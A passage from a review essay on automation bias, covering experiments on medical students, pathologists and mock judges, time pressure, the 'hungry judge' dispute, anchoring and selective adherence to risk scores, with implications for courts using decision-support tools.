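The same group analysed the data again in *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2018). Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera expected complex scenarios to raise cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, and higher load to produce more errors. Students did find the complex scenarios significantly more demanding, and alerts reduced cognitive load in those scenarios.

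Contrary to the second expectation, students who made omission errors reported lower load than students who did not, and there was no difference for commission errors. The researchers concluded that students who missed unsafe medicines had put too little effort into the task. But checking may itself have increased the load, because looking up several medicines and comparing them with the patient's history makes the task more tiring. In either case, the errors did not come mainly from students who felt overwhelmed.

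This finding appears to conflict with the 2017 review, which linked automation bias to the load people experience in decision tasks and proposed reducing that load. Both could be right if people tend to skip checks they expect to be demanding, since those who skip a check would experience less load than those who carry it out. Load ratings from judges would be ambiguous in the same way, because a judge who reports little load when using a tool may have stopped checking it.

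In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) then examined the log of which drug references students opened and for how long, leaving out the interrupted scenarios. Students opened at least one reference in 65% of scenarios. They spent an estimated 34% of their time reading references when there were no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were correct.

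Students with wrong alerts were also less likely than unaided students to open the reference for the unsafe medicine, so the system reduced checking. Students who did not open that reference made more omission errors, and those who did not look up the medicine behind a false alarm made more commission errors. This link between checking and errors is a correlation, because students chose whether to check. More conscientious students may have both opened more references and known more about medicines.

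Of the students who consulted the reference that contradicted a false alarm, 46% still withheld the safe medicine. This resembles the "looking but not seeing" that Manzey and colleagues observed, but nobody asked these students immediately afterwards what they had read, so some may have understood the entry and followed the alert anyway. Students who avoided errors spent a larger share of their time on references. The researchers infer that checking varies in thoroughness and should not be treated as all-or-nothing.

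Complexity did affect checking, even though it had no effect on errors. The share of time spent on references fell from 34% in simple scenarios to 20% in complex ones. A rough calculation shows how little the students added. The median simple scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds, so 34% is about 55 seconds; the median complex scenario took 5 minutes 25 seconds, so 20% is a little over a minute. Students therefore read references for roughly the same time whether the patient had three medicines or eight. (The percentages come only from scenarios in which students opened a reference, so these times are approximate.)

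The three researchers call it "puzzling" that participants checked less but made no more errors. They suggest that even the simple scenarios may have been complex enough to produce the bias, so adding complexity would change little. That is possible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any null result. Testing it would require a still simpler version in which the bias disappears.

### Difficult decisions and difficult checks

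The prescribing experiments varied task complexity, while the 2017 review rated verification complexity. The two often rise together, but not always. A judge may agonise over whether to release a defendant even though the risk score takes five minutes to check, or may have to rule on a simple procedural point using a summary that takes all day to verify.

This distinction explains the result for commission errors fairly well. To check a false alarm about one medicine, a student had to open one reference entry and compare it with the patient's details. The complex scenarios contained more details to compare, but the other seven medicines needed no further checks unless the alarm concerned an interaction. Verification complexity therefore rose much less than the number of medicines did, so there was less reason to expect more commission errors.

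This explanation does not account for the result for omission errors. When the system gives no alert, the student has to check whether any medicine on the list is unsafe, which could mean looking up eight medicines instead of three. According to the 2019 paper, complex scenarios required more verification. Yet students opened the reference for the unsafe medicine about as often in complex scenarios as in simple ones, and missed it about as often. They may never have intended to look up the whole list and checked only the medicines that seemed suspicious, in which case a longer list of ordinary medicines would make little difference. Judges may treat a file in much the same way, turning to the documents that usually cause trouble.

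An experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), which Lyell and colleagues contrast with their own, came closer to varying the difficulty of checking. In the easier version, participants monitored dials with the danger zones marked. In the harder version, they saw only numbers and had to remember the critical values for four kinds of reading, and they performed worse. Bailey and Scerbo called this task complexity, but participants in both versions had to decide whether a reading was outside its normal range, and the harder display mainly made the answer take more work to check. People without automation would presumably also find the numbers harder, so the result alone does not show that reliance on the automation grew.

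Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, deliberately varied how hard it was to check an AI's answers. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI gave only its answer, participants had to work through the maze to check it, so a harder maze also made checking harder. In the prescribing system, a harder task did not make a false alarm harder to check.

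In some conditions the AI also explained its answer, for example by marking a route that participants could follow by eye. On hard mazes this reduced over-reliance, measured as agreement with wrong answers. On easy mazes it did not, presumably because participants could already check the answer easily. Making the explanations harder to use, as other studies in the series did, also affected over-reliance, as did paying participants more for correct answers. In the last study the researchers estimated how much participants valued the different explanations by measuring what they would give up to avoid mental effort.

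Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh effort against benefit when deciding whether to check. They suggest that explanations often fail in other experiments because reading them is hardly less work than doing the task, which may account for some of the disappointing results in Romeo and Conti's review. Their evidence supports the verification-complexity claim better than the 2017 review does, because they varied the effort of checking within one kind of task. However, that task was solving mazes, where a route is either open or blocked, whereas a judge who follows a summary's page references has to decide whether the passages support the summary.

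Students in the prescribing experiment may have checked poorly partly because they had little to gain from the effort. They could open a reference with a click, but no real patient would suffer from a mistake, and their reward for taking part was two cinema vouchers and a certificate. Judges have more at stake, so the size of the effect among these students is a poor guide to its size in court.

### A simple model of when people check

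The cost-benefit idea can be written as a rule. A person checks a system's output if

*p × L > C*,

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss if a wrong output goes unnoticed, and *C* is the cost of checking. All costs must be in the same unit, and for a judge a convenient one is minutes of work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge would give up 600 minutes to avoid acting on a wrong output. The judge has two tools, each wrong in 5% of cases. One produces a one-page risk score, and the judge can check its inputs against the criminal record in five minutes. The other summarises a 300-page record, which takes 300 minutes to read at a minute a page.

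| | One-page score | Summary of a 300-page record |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, *p* | 5% | 5% |
| Loss from an unnoticed error, *L* | 600 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Expected loss without a check, *p × L* | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cost of a full check, *C* | 5 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Does the rule favour checking? | Yes | No |
| Chance of error at which checking becomes worthwhile, *C ÷ L* | 0.8% | 50% |

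The judge checks every score and never checks the summary in full. If each tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 from each are wrong. Assuming for now that a check always finds the error, the judge catches all 50 wrong scores and none of the wrong summaries. The judge trusts both tools equally and cares equally about mistakes, so the whole difference comes from how much effort checking takes. The judge would read the full record only if the judge believed the summary was at least as likely to be wrong as right.

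Suppose the release decision becomes harder because the defendant faces more charges and the arguments are more evenly balanced. If the score's inputs are as easy to verify as before, *C* remains five minutes and the rule gives the same answer. Harder cases can even encourage checking if people know that the system makes more mistakes on them. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which people steered ships past each other with automated advice. The advice was programmed to be wrong more often on difficult trials, a pattern the paper describes as highly plausible in practice. In the model, greater task complexity can therefore increase checking, reduce it or leave it unchanged, while greater verification complexity by itself always discourages it.

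Even a one-page output can be hard to check. Hondrich and Ruschemeier discuss the claim that COMPAS used more than 130 input variables but left out the severity of the current crime, and that judges did not know about the omission. To verify such a score, a judge would need the inputs and some account of how the tool combined them. If the vendor does not disclose these, the judge cannot complete the check, however much effort they make. Hondrich and Ruschemeier argue more generally that the system must be checkable, the user must be capable of checking it and the circumstances must allow it, and that a failure in any of these limits the whole arrangement.

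The model also allows only a full check or none. A judge with the 300-page record might instead read the 20 pages most likely to matter. If those pages would expose 80% of the summary's errors, reading them would take 20 minutes and save an expected 24, so it would be worthwhile under the rule. The judge would still miss 10 of the 50 wrong summaries. The advantage of a partial check depends on choosing the right pages, which is difficult when the summary omits something the judge does not know exists.

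The calculation also assumes that a check always catches the error. If judges who checked still followed the wrong score as often as students who consulted the reference still followed the false alarm, 46% of the 50 wrong scores, or 23, would go uncorrected after a check. The expected benefit of checking would fall from 30 minutes to about 16. Checking would still be worth the five minutes it takes, but easy verification would no longer come close to eliminating the error.

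The rule also requires people to know *p*, and usually they can only guess it. In the mammogram study described earlier, the experimenters first showed radiologists ten correct suggestions to make the system seem credible. The system was then wrong on 12 of the next 40 images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning that recounts the study, also raises the concern that fluent, assured text from generative models may convey more confidence than it deserves, though none of the studies it identified tested this directly. A judge who reads a polished summary may therefore estimate the chance of error at well below 5%.

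The results from the same radiologists show that the effort of checking a suggestion cannot be measured by the number of documents to open. The image was already in front of them, but wrong suggestions still misled even the most experienced. Interpreting an image may take a lot of effort even though it is a single step, or the suggestion may have influenced what the radiologists saw. The model can account for only the first explanation.

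People may also not recalculate for each case. Of the 120 medical students, 34 opened at least one reference in every scenario in the 2019 analysis, and 11 opened none. These look more like personal habits than responses to individual cases. Prior beliefs can also interfere. A judge who already thinks a defendant is dangerous may see no reason to doubt a high score, so *p* depends on the defendant as much as on the tool. That would produce selective adherence even if both kinds of score were equally easy to verify.

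The person who does the checking is often not the person harmed by a mistake. In the example, *L* is the loss the judge assigns to an error. It could be far larger if it included everything a wrongly detained defendant loses. With a 5% chance of error, reading the full record becomes worthwhile once *L* exceeds 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours of work, and many people would consider weeks in jail a greater loss than that. The rule predicts what a judge may be tempted to do, but a judge can have a legal duty to read the evidence regardless of the result.

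Finally, *C*, the burden of a check, depends on what else the person could do with the time. The medical students had no imposed time limit, so a student who looked up every medicine lost only a few minutes. For a judge with a full list of hearings, spending five minutes on one defendant's score may shorten the next defendant's hearing. In that case, *C* is higher than it would be if measured only in minutes.

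## Experiments under time pressure and what they imply for busy courts

A full court list leaves judges less time to check a decision-support system's output, so they might defer to it more. Romeo and Conti adopt Goddard and colleagues' view that time pressure makes automation bias more likely. Experiments with time limits only partly support that view. People in a hurry often follow a system more, but in some experiments they followed it less, and greater reliance did not always bring more errors.

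### Two effects of time pressure

Time pressure favours accepting the system's output. Suppose a judge has ten minutes for a bail hearing and needs five to compare a risk score with the criminal record. That leaves five minutes for everything else. In a six-minute hearing, the same check would leave only one, so the judge will probably skip it. The judge will also have had less time to form a view from the file, and so will have little to compare with the score.

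But advice also takes time to read and weigh. A judge who has already read the file and reached a view may receive a score with a four-page explanation a minute before the ruling is due. Keeping the original view is quicker than reconsidering it, so the judge may ignore the advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Which effect is stronger should depend on how long the advice takes to absorb and whether the person sees it before or after forming a view.

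### Experiments in which reliance rose

In an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009), people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure complied with it more and matched or beat its performance. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, found that this advantage was smaller when people were searching for targets that were easy to find.

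*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reports a related experiment that varied the reliability of the aid. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission, and those under time pressure depended on the aid more. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable but damaged it when the aid was unreliable. Time pressure can therefore worsen over-reliance on a bad system, though it can also help people who would otherwise rely too little on a good one.

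In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked online participants to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens by working through a set of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The best medicine scored one point and an inferior one half a point, so the AI alone would have averaged 0.70 points. In the time-pressure condition, participants saw one countdown for the session and another for each puzzle, with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle that they could exceed.

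In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Those who saw the AI's recommendation alongside the puzzle agreed with inferior or wrong recommendations 51% of the time without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. People who had worked against the clock kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare. If judges do the same, habits they form on busy days may persist when the court is quiet.

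The second experiment, with 316 participants, avoided this problem by keeping each person in one condition for 20 minutes. Each arrow in the table points from the figure for people without clocks to the figure for people with them.

| Help from the AI | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Agreement with flawed recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Recommendation shown with the puzzle | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
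| Recommendation shown after a first answer | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, time pressure significantly increased their agreement with flawed recommendations, by 18 percentage points. Yet their average score hardly fell, while people without the AI did much worse under pressure. Compared with having no AI, seeing the recommendation with the puzzle raised scores by 0.11 points per puzzle without time pressure and by 0.23 with it. These gains are approximate because the groups without AI were half the size of the others. Relying more on the AI under time pressure was therefore partly sensible, by the standard of Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker.

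It is also unclear how much of the 18-point rise is automation bias. The measure used here subtracts the errors that people make without advice, and hurried people made more of those too. Some participants who agreed with a flawed recommendation under pressure would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. The scores are averaged over all the puzzles, so they cannot separate these cases from the ones in which the AI misled someone.

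Swaroop and colleagues also split participants into halves by how often they agreed with flawed recommendations. With or without timers, the half that relied less on the AI outscored both the AI alone and people working without it, and the other half did not. Agreeing with a flawed recommendation lowers a person's score by definition, so this comparison is less informative than it looks. People's agreement in the first ten minutes also predicted their agreement in the last ten, which is a more useful result. Reliance seems to be partly a personal habit, so a court-wide average could conceal a few judges who defer a great deal.

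### Less time to look at the evidence

The time limits in that experiment covered the whole decision, whereas Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, limited only the time for looking at the evidence. They asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, and the photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer, with no limit on response time. They knew the system was right in 92.3% of cases.

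Participants changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after seeing the photographs for two seconds, and in 14.8% after seeing them for ten. But as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, people who saw the faces for less time started with more wrong answers, and so had more occasion to disagree with an accurate system. The published averages imply that first answers were wrong in about 37% of the two-second trials and 32% of the ten-second trials. Changed answers therefore equalled 48% of initial mistakes in the shorter condition and 46% in the longer one. This rough calculation suggests that people who disagreed with the system deferred to it about equally often in both conditions. Reliance may hardly have risen under Guo and colleagues' definition, which counts only disagreements.

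When the system was wrong, its verdict lowered accuracy at every viewing time, and the drop was not significantly larger at shorter times. Accuracy on these trials fell by 44% of its initial level after two-second views and by 31% after ten-second views. But each participant saw only two system errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The 2026 study *Stuck on Suggestions* is closer to judges' situation because it tested professionals on a task they knew. Its 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. Average reliance on the AI was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

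The countdown did not change how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, which happened in 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. When wrong advice did overturn a right answer, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is weak, because it comes from 19 widely scattered errors in each condition and the researchers did not test the difference for significance. Across all the images, the countdown raised the experts' average error only from 11.7 to 12.2 points when they used the AI, and from 13.6 to 15.3 when they worked alone.

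Time pressure might also affect which advice people follow. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) analysed the same 28 experts for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own mistaken one, a form of selective adherence. The researchers had expected the countdown to strengthen this tendency but reported that it weakened it. However, their test measured how closely the gap between the final estimate and the AI's estimate tracked the gap between the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Anyone who gives all advice more weight will show a weaker link on that test, so the result may only reflect the experts' greater overall reliance on the AI under time pressure.

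Rosbach and colleagues also cite research with contrary findings. Time pressure increased confirmation bias in an experiment on legal judgment by Hernandez and Preston, and Ask and Granhag found that criminal investigators relied more on their existing beliefs when short of time. If judges react like the investigators, a heavy caseload could strengthen selective adherence to risk scores.

### Less time to consider the advice

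In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated two periods that most experiments combine: the time people had to study a problem before giving a first answer, and the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed the AI less when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of time pressure before the first answer depended on the task. Participants also tended to stick to their first answers, which fits the idea that people short of time keep the view they already have.

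Other experiments also complicate the claim that time pressure increases reliance. Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen luggage X-rays with no aid, a highly reliable aid or an unreliable one. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites the study as evidence that reliance can fall under time pressure. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. Accuracy can fall because people accept more wrong advice, reject more correct advice or both, so this result does not by itself show greater deference.

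Much of the disagreement seems to depend on whether people saw the advice before or after answering. Reliance rose most clearly when a short recommendation was on the screen while people were still working out their own answer, and it fell when they had already answered and had little time to reconsider. Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment does not fully fit this pattern, because agreement with flawed advice also rose somewhat among people who had answered first, though they were under time pressure at both stages.

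On this reading, a hurried judge who finds a risk score on the first page of the file is more likely to defer to it than one who forms a view from the file before seeing the score. A case summary is probably more dangerous than a score seen at either point, because relying on it saves the judge the most time.

### Caseload and the "hungry judge"

None of these experiments varied time pressure for judges using a decision-support system. Most of the time limits were in seconds, and the participants worked on pictures and puzzles. Any claim that heavy caseloads make judges defer to software therefore extends the results to different people, different tasks and a different kind of pressure.

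Some judicial decisions are quick. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published a study of 1,112 Israeli parole decisions that eight judges made on 50 days. The judges dealt with 14 to 35 cases a day and averaged just under six minutes on each. The participants in these experiments had less time, but a parole file contains much more than a logic puzzle. At six minutes each, even 35 cases take only three and a half hours, so a short average does not prove that the judges were short of time. Caseload figures have the same weakness unless they come with the hours available and the time judges spend preparing.

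The parole study became famous for finding that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, with the rate returning to about 65% after a meal break. Danziger and his co-authors attributed the decline to mental fatigue, which they thought led judges to choose the easier option of keeping a prisoner in prison. Advocates of algorithmic advice often cite this "hungry judge" effect, arguing that software does not get tired.

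The inference depends on cases arriving in an order unrelated to their merits. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court staff and found that the order was not random. The panel tried to finish the cases from one prison before taking a break, and it usually heard prisoners without lawyers last. Those prisoners were less likely to win parole at any hour. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the pattern remained when they took legal representation into account, but they did not report how much smaller it became.

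Andreas Glöckner showed in 2016 that sensible planning could produce a similar pattern without fatigue. He simulated a judge with 60 minutes and a random sequence of cases, 36% of which deserved a favourable ruling. Favourable rulings took longer, as they did in the real data, and the judge ended the session when the next case would not fit in the remaining time. Near the end of a session only short cases fitted, and those were mostly refusals, so the rate of favourable rulings fell sharply although the judge decided every case correctly. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that the original effect was implausibly large, because if hunger impaired people that much, society would fall into minor chaos every day shortly before noon.

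The dispute is not over. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) used new data on Israeli parole decisions from 2005 to 2008 and found a "similar, though weaker, pattern". The pattern held when prisoners with and without lawyers were analysed separately, and 11 other recorded characteristics did not differ between earlier and later cases. The team also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that planning was the main cause. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, and the data come from the same parole system, so this is not an independent replication. It makes a modest effect of case order more plausible, but not a fall to almost zero. Even a real effect would be evidence about tiredness, hunger or mood rather than time pressure, because these can affect a judge who has plenty of time.

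When judges choose the order of their cases, court records can make them seem to defer more to a risk score under time pressure, even if the pressure changes none of their decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruling in line with the score takes five minutes, while an override takes ten because the judge must write reasons. With seven minutes left before lunch, a judge who can tell roughly how long each case will take picks one in which the score seems right and leaves the likely override for the afternoon. In the records, judges will follow the score almost every time just before lunch and override it more often just afterwards, although they would have decided every case the same way at any hour.

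A court could rule out this explanation by assigning cases to time slots at random and not letting judges postpone them. If judges still followed mistaken scores more often late in the session, researchers would have to separate fatigue from time pressure. Fatigue should build up over the morning even when the list is running early, while time pressure should ease as soon as a cancelled hearing frees up time.

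## Mock judges given wrong advice by a system

In some experiments, the participants make decisions about defendants or other people's jobs, which is closer to a judge's work than solving puzzles or writing prescriptions. Most participants are members of the public. Wrong advice from a system makes their judgments worse, although few of them adopt it outright.

### Two experiments with planted errors

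For *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 people from Spain to judge three defendants, one accused of homicide, one of threats and one of trespassing. For each case, participants read seven witness statements. All seven pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, though two did so less clearly. Participants also saw a supposed AI system's rating of the probability of guilt as high or low. The experimenters had written the ratings to match the statements in the first two cases and contradict them in the third. They did not tell participants how often the system was right.

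One group of 76 saw the AI's rating first and clicked a button to confirm or modify it. They then gave their own verdict (high, medium or low probability of guilt) on a screen that no longer showed the rating. The other 74 gave their own verdict first, then saw the rating and confirmed or modified it.

| First experiment | Saw the rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict right in the case where the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
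| Own verdict right in both cases where the AI was correct | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Right answer when confirming or modifying the wrong rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the wrong rating | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People who judged first, without any advice, provide the baseline for measuring automation bias. Their error rate was 33.8%, compared with 63.2% for people given wrong advice, a bias of about 29 percentage points. Correct advice helped considerably.

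Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating. Another 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". Hedging was therefore the most common response, and it was scored as an error. A trial judge cannot return a verdict of "medium", so it is unclear how these people would have decided in court. In a bail hearing, a judge who was similarly hesitant could release the defendant with conditions.

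Hedging may also have been reasonable. Participants did not know how accurate the system was, and people without advice were wrong a third of the time. By Guo and colleagues' standard, a person who thinks a system is about as reliable as they are should become less certain when its advice differs from their own judgment. The experiment shows that wrong advice did harm, but it does not show that participants failed to weigh the evidence.

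The second experiment had 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries and used nine cases. The AI was wrong in three of them. The researchers removed the ambiguous statements to make the right verdicts obvious. Participants gave their own verdicts on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high). The last column of this table is a rough calculation that treats a "low" rating as 0 and a "high" one as 100.

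| Statements pointed to | AI's rating | Average verdict without advice | Average verdict after advice | Share of the distance to the AI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | Low (correct) | 18.9 | 16.9 | 11% |
| Innocence | High (wrong) | 18.1 | 28.2 | 12% |
| Guilt | High (correct) | 77.8 | 81.3 | 16% |
| Guilt | Low (wrong) | 79.8 | 70.8 | 11% |

Only the two shifts after wrong advice were statistically significant. Agudo and colleagues conclude that wrong advice matters more than correct advice. A simpler explanation, suggested by the last column, is that participants gave the AI roughly the same small weight whether it was right or wrong. Wrong ratings moved them further because those ratings were further from what they would have said anyway. Even after wrong advice, the average verdict stayed on the correct side of 50.

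### What the order changed

Judging a case before seeing the system's advice helped only until the advice appeared. In the first experiment, accuracy in the group that judged first fell from 66.2% to 43.2% after they saw the wrong rating, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. In the second experiment, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others were right in all three cases with wrong ratings.

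The large difference in the first row of the first table is between people who had seen wrong advice and people who had not yet seen any. It is therefore not an effect of order on final decisions. Order made little difference once everyone had seen the wrong advice.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had online participants predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. According to Agudo and colleagues, the most accurate participants were those who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's. The two results can both be right, because Green and Chen's figure combines correct and incorrect advice, while Agudo's team analyzed incorrect advice separately.

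### Anchoring in legal decisions

Agudo and colleagues suspect that anchoring, the pull of a first number or answer on later judgment, affected their participants. In experiments by Birte Englich and others, participants, including professional judges, gave longer prison terms after hearing a higher number. The effect was about the same whether the number came from a prosecutor, a journalist or a computer science student. Participants moved towards the prosecutor's demand even when they knew it was random.

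*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies of decisions such as damages and prison terms, with 8,549 participants in total. It measured the effect of an anchor, a number that can influence a person's answer, as the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. The effect was 0.58 between people who saw an anchor and people who saw none, and 0.91 between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one. Studies with small effects are less likely to be published, and correcting for this reduced the estimates to 0.40 and 0.62. If sentences for a crime had a standard deviation of 12 months, an effect of 0.40 would move the average by about five months.

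Legal training offered little protection. Compared with no anchor, the effect was 0.49 for professionals, a category that included law students, and 0.64 for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Numbers with no legal relevance also had an effect of 0.52.

Psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. On one account, a person first considers whether the anchor could be right, which brings supporting evidence to mind and so influences the answer. A judge who anchored on a high risk score in this way would remember the damaging parts of the file more readily and might cite them in the ruling. On another account, the anchor changes only how the person uses the scale, so the judge would choose a higher number without seeing the case any differently. Bystranowski and colleagues found that the evidence does not favour either account.

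*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a later review of anchoring in general, also found a large average effect, but the effect was weaker or absent for numbers that people merely happened to see. This exception probably does not apply to risk scores, because the court gives them to the judge to consider.

### Separating anchoring from automation bias

A single score can cause both anchoring and automation bias, but the two are distinct. Anchoring can occur without a machine, and automation bias can result from advice that contains no number. A judge anchored by a score may still have read the whole file, while a judge who uses the score in place of the file shows automation bias. Agudo's participants had the witness statements before they saw the rating, so they had at least encountered the contrary evidence, but the experiments did not measure how carefully they weighed it.

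In *Combined anchoring* (2021), 475 German law students chose a sentence after seeing recommendations from the prosecution and the defence. Both recommendations influenced the sentences, but their order had no effect. Anchoring can therefore occur without favouring the first number, which makes an order effect a poor test for it.

A better test would give the same wrong suggestion to several groups and vary only its source. The error rates below are invented.

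| Source of the wrong suggestion | Error rate | Increase over the row above | What the increase measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 20% | – | – |
| A number that participants know is random | 26% | 6 points | Anchoring |
| A human expert | 38% | 12 points | Deference to advice |
| A system as accurate as the expert | 43% | 5 points | Extra deference to a machine |

The measure of automation bias used so far would give 43 − 20 = 23 points here, but only five of those points depend on the adviser being a machine. Agudo's experiments had only the first and last of these groups, so their 29 points could be any mixture of the three effects. If results in court matched this table, replacing the software with a probation officer's estimate would remove only a small part of the problem. To find out whether people were using the suggestion in place of the evidence, researchers would also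 need to record which evidence each group consulted.

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) reported three Dutch experiments in which participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signals from other sources. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert in any of the experiments, which involved 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, respectively.

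They report this as no evidence of automation bias, which is correct if automation bias means deferring more to a machine than to an expert. But the comparison would show no difference even if an algorithm and an expert both misled people, as long as they did so equally often. The experiments therefore do not conflict with Agudo's finding that wrong advice from a system reduces accuracy.

### Advice that changed few predictions

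In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) showed 103 Americans short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, saw a computer program's prediction and then answered again. The researchers told participants that the program was right for 68% of defendants.

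Participants agreed with the program from the start in 71.7% of their 5,150 predictions, so they had no reason to change those. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer 340 times, which is a reliance of 23% by Guo and colleagues' definition. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi instead cite the share of all predictions that participants changed, 390 or 7.6%, as evidence that algorithmic advice has a modest effect. That share includes the cases where participants already agreed with the program.

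The advice raised accuracy only from 60.2% to 61.6%. Because every change either corrected a wrong prediction or made a correct one wrong, these figures imply that participants corrected about 230 predictions but introduced about 160 new errors.

In a follow-up study, participants learned after each case what the defendant had done. This did not noticeably affect how often they changed their predictions, even when most of the early advice was wrong. Manzey and colleagues' students, by contrast, checked more carefully after seeing their aid fail. People who already know that a program is wrong for about a third of defendants may learn little from one more mistake. Each group in the follow-up had only 20 participants, so the study could also have missed a moderate effect. In a third study, paying participants for correct predictions did not make them respond more to the advice, but paying them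 to follow it did.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, found a much stronger influence. They asked 554 online participants to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, in steps of ten percentage points. Some participants saw a risk score with each defendant's description and others did not. For each defendant, the researchers calculated:

*influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)*

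A value of 0 means participants ignored the score and 1 means they adopted it. The average was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a person would estimate a defendant's risk at 20% and sees a score of 40%. An influence of 0.61 would raise the estimate to about 32%. If the same person were asked only whether the defendant will reoffend, they would probably say no before and after seeing the score, and the experiment would record no change. Green and Chen's participants also saw the score while forming their estimates, whereas Grgić-Hlača's had already given an answer before they saw it.

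An influence of 0.61 is not in itself automation bias, because the score was usually worth following. The researchers used 50% as the cut-off for predicting that a defendant would miss court or be arrested. Among defendants who did neither, participants wrongly predicted a violation in 17.7% of cases without the score and 14.8% with it. The score alone did so in 10.1%. Measuring automation bias would require separate results for cases where the score was misleading, which Green and Chen did not report.

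### Selective adherence

The study of teachers' contracts mentioned earlier was Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment. Participants favoured predictions that matched an ethnic stereotype about equally whether the predictions came from an algorithm or a human expert, so selective adherence is not specific to algorithms.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Shortly before the experiment, a scandal had broken over Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but there was no comparable test of civil servants before the scandal, and officials may differ from the public in other ways.

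Green and Chen found a related pattern with defendants' race. When the score was higher than the estimate people made without it, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both. The practical difference was small, since the higher scores raised estimates by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This gap was statistically significant in one analysis but not in another.

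Part of the gap arose because participants gave more weight to high scores for people with more previous convictions, who were more often Black. Those convictions were already factored into the score, so participants in effect counted them twice. A judge could make the same mistake without holding any stereotype, by treating a long criminal record as independent confirmation of a high score.

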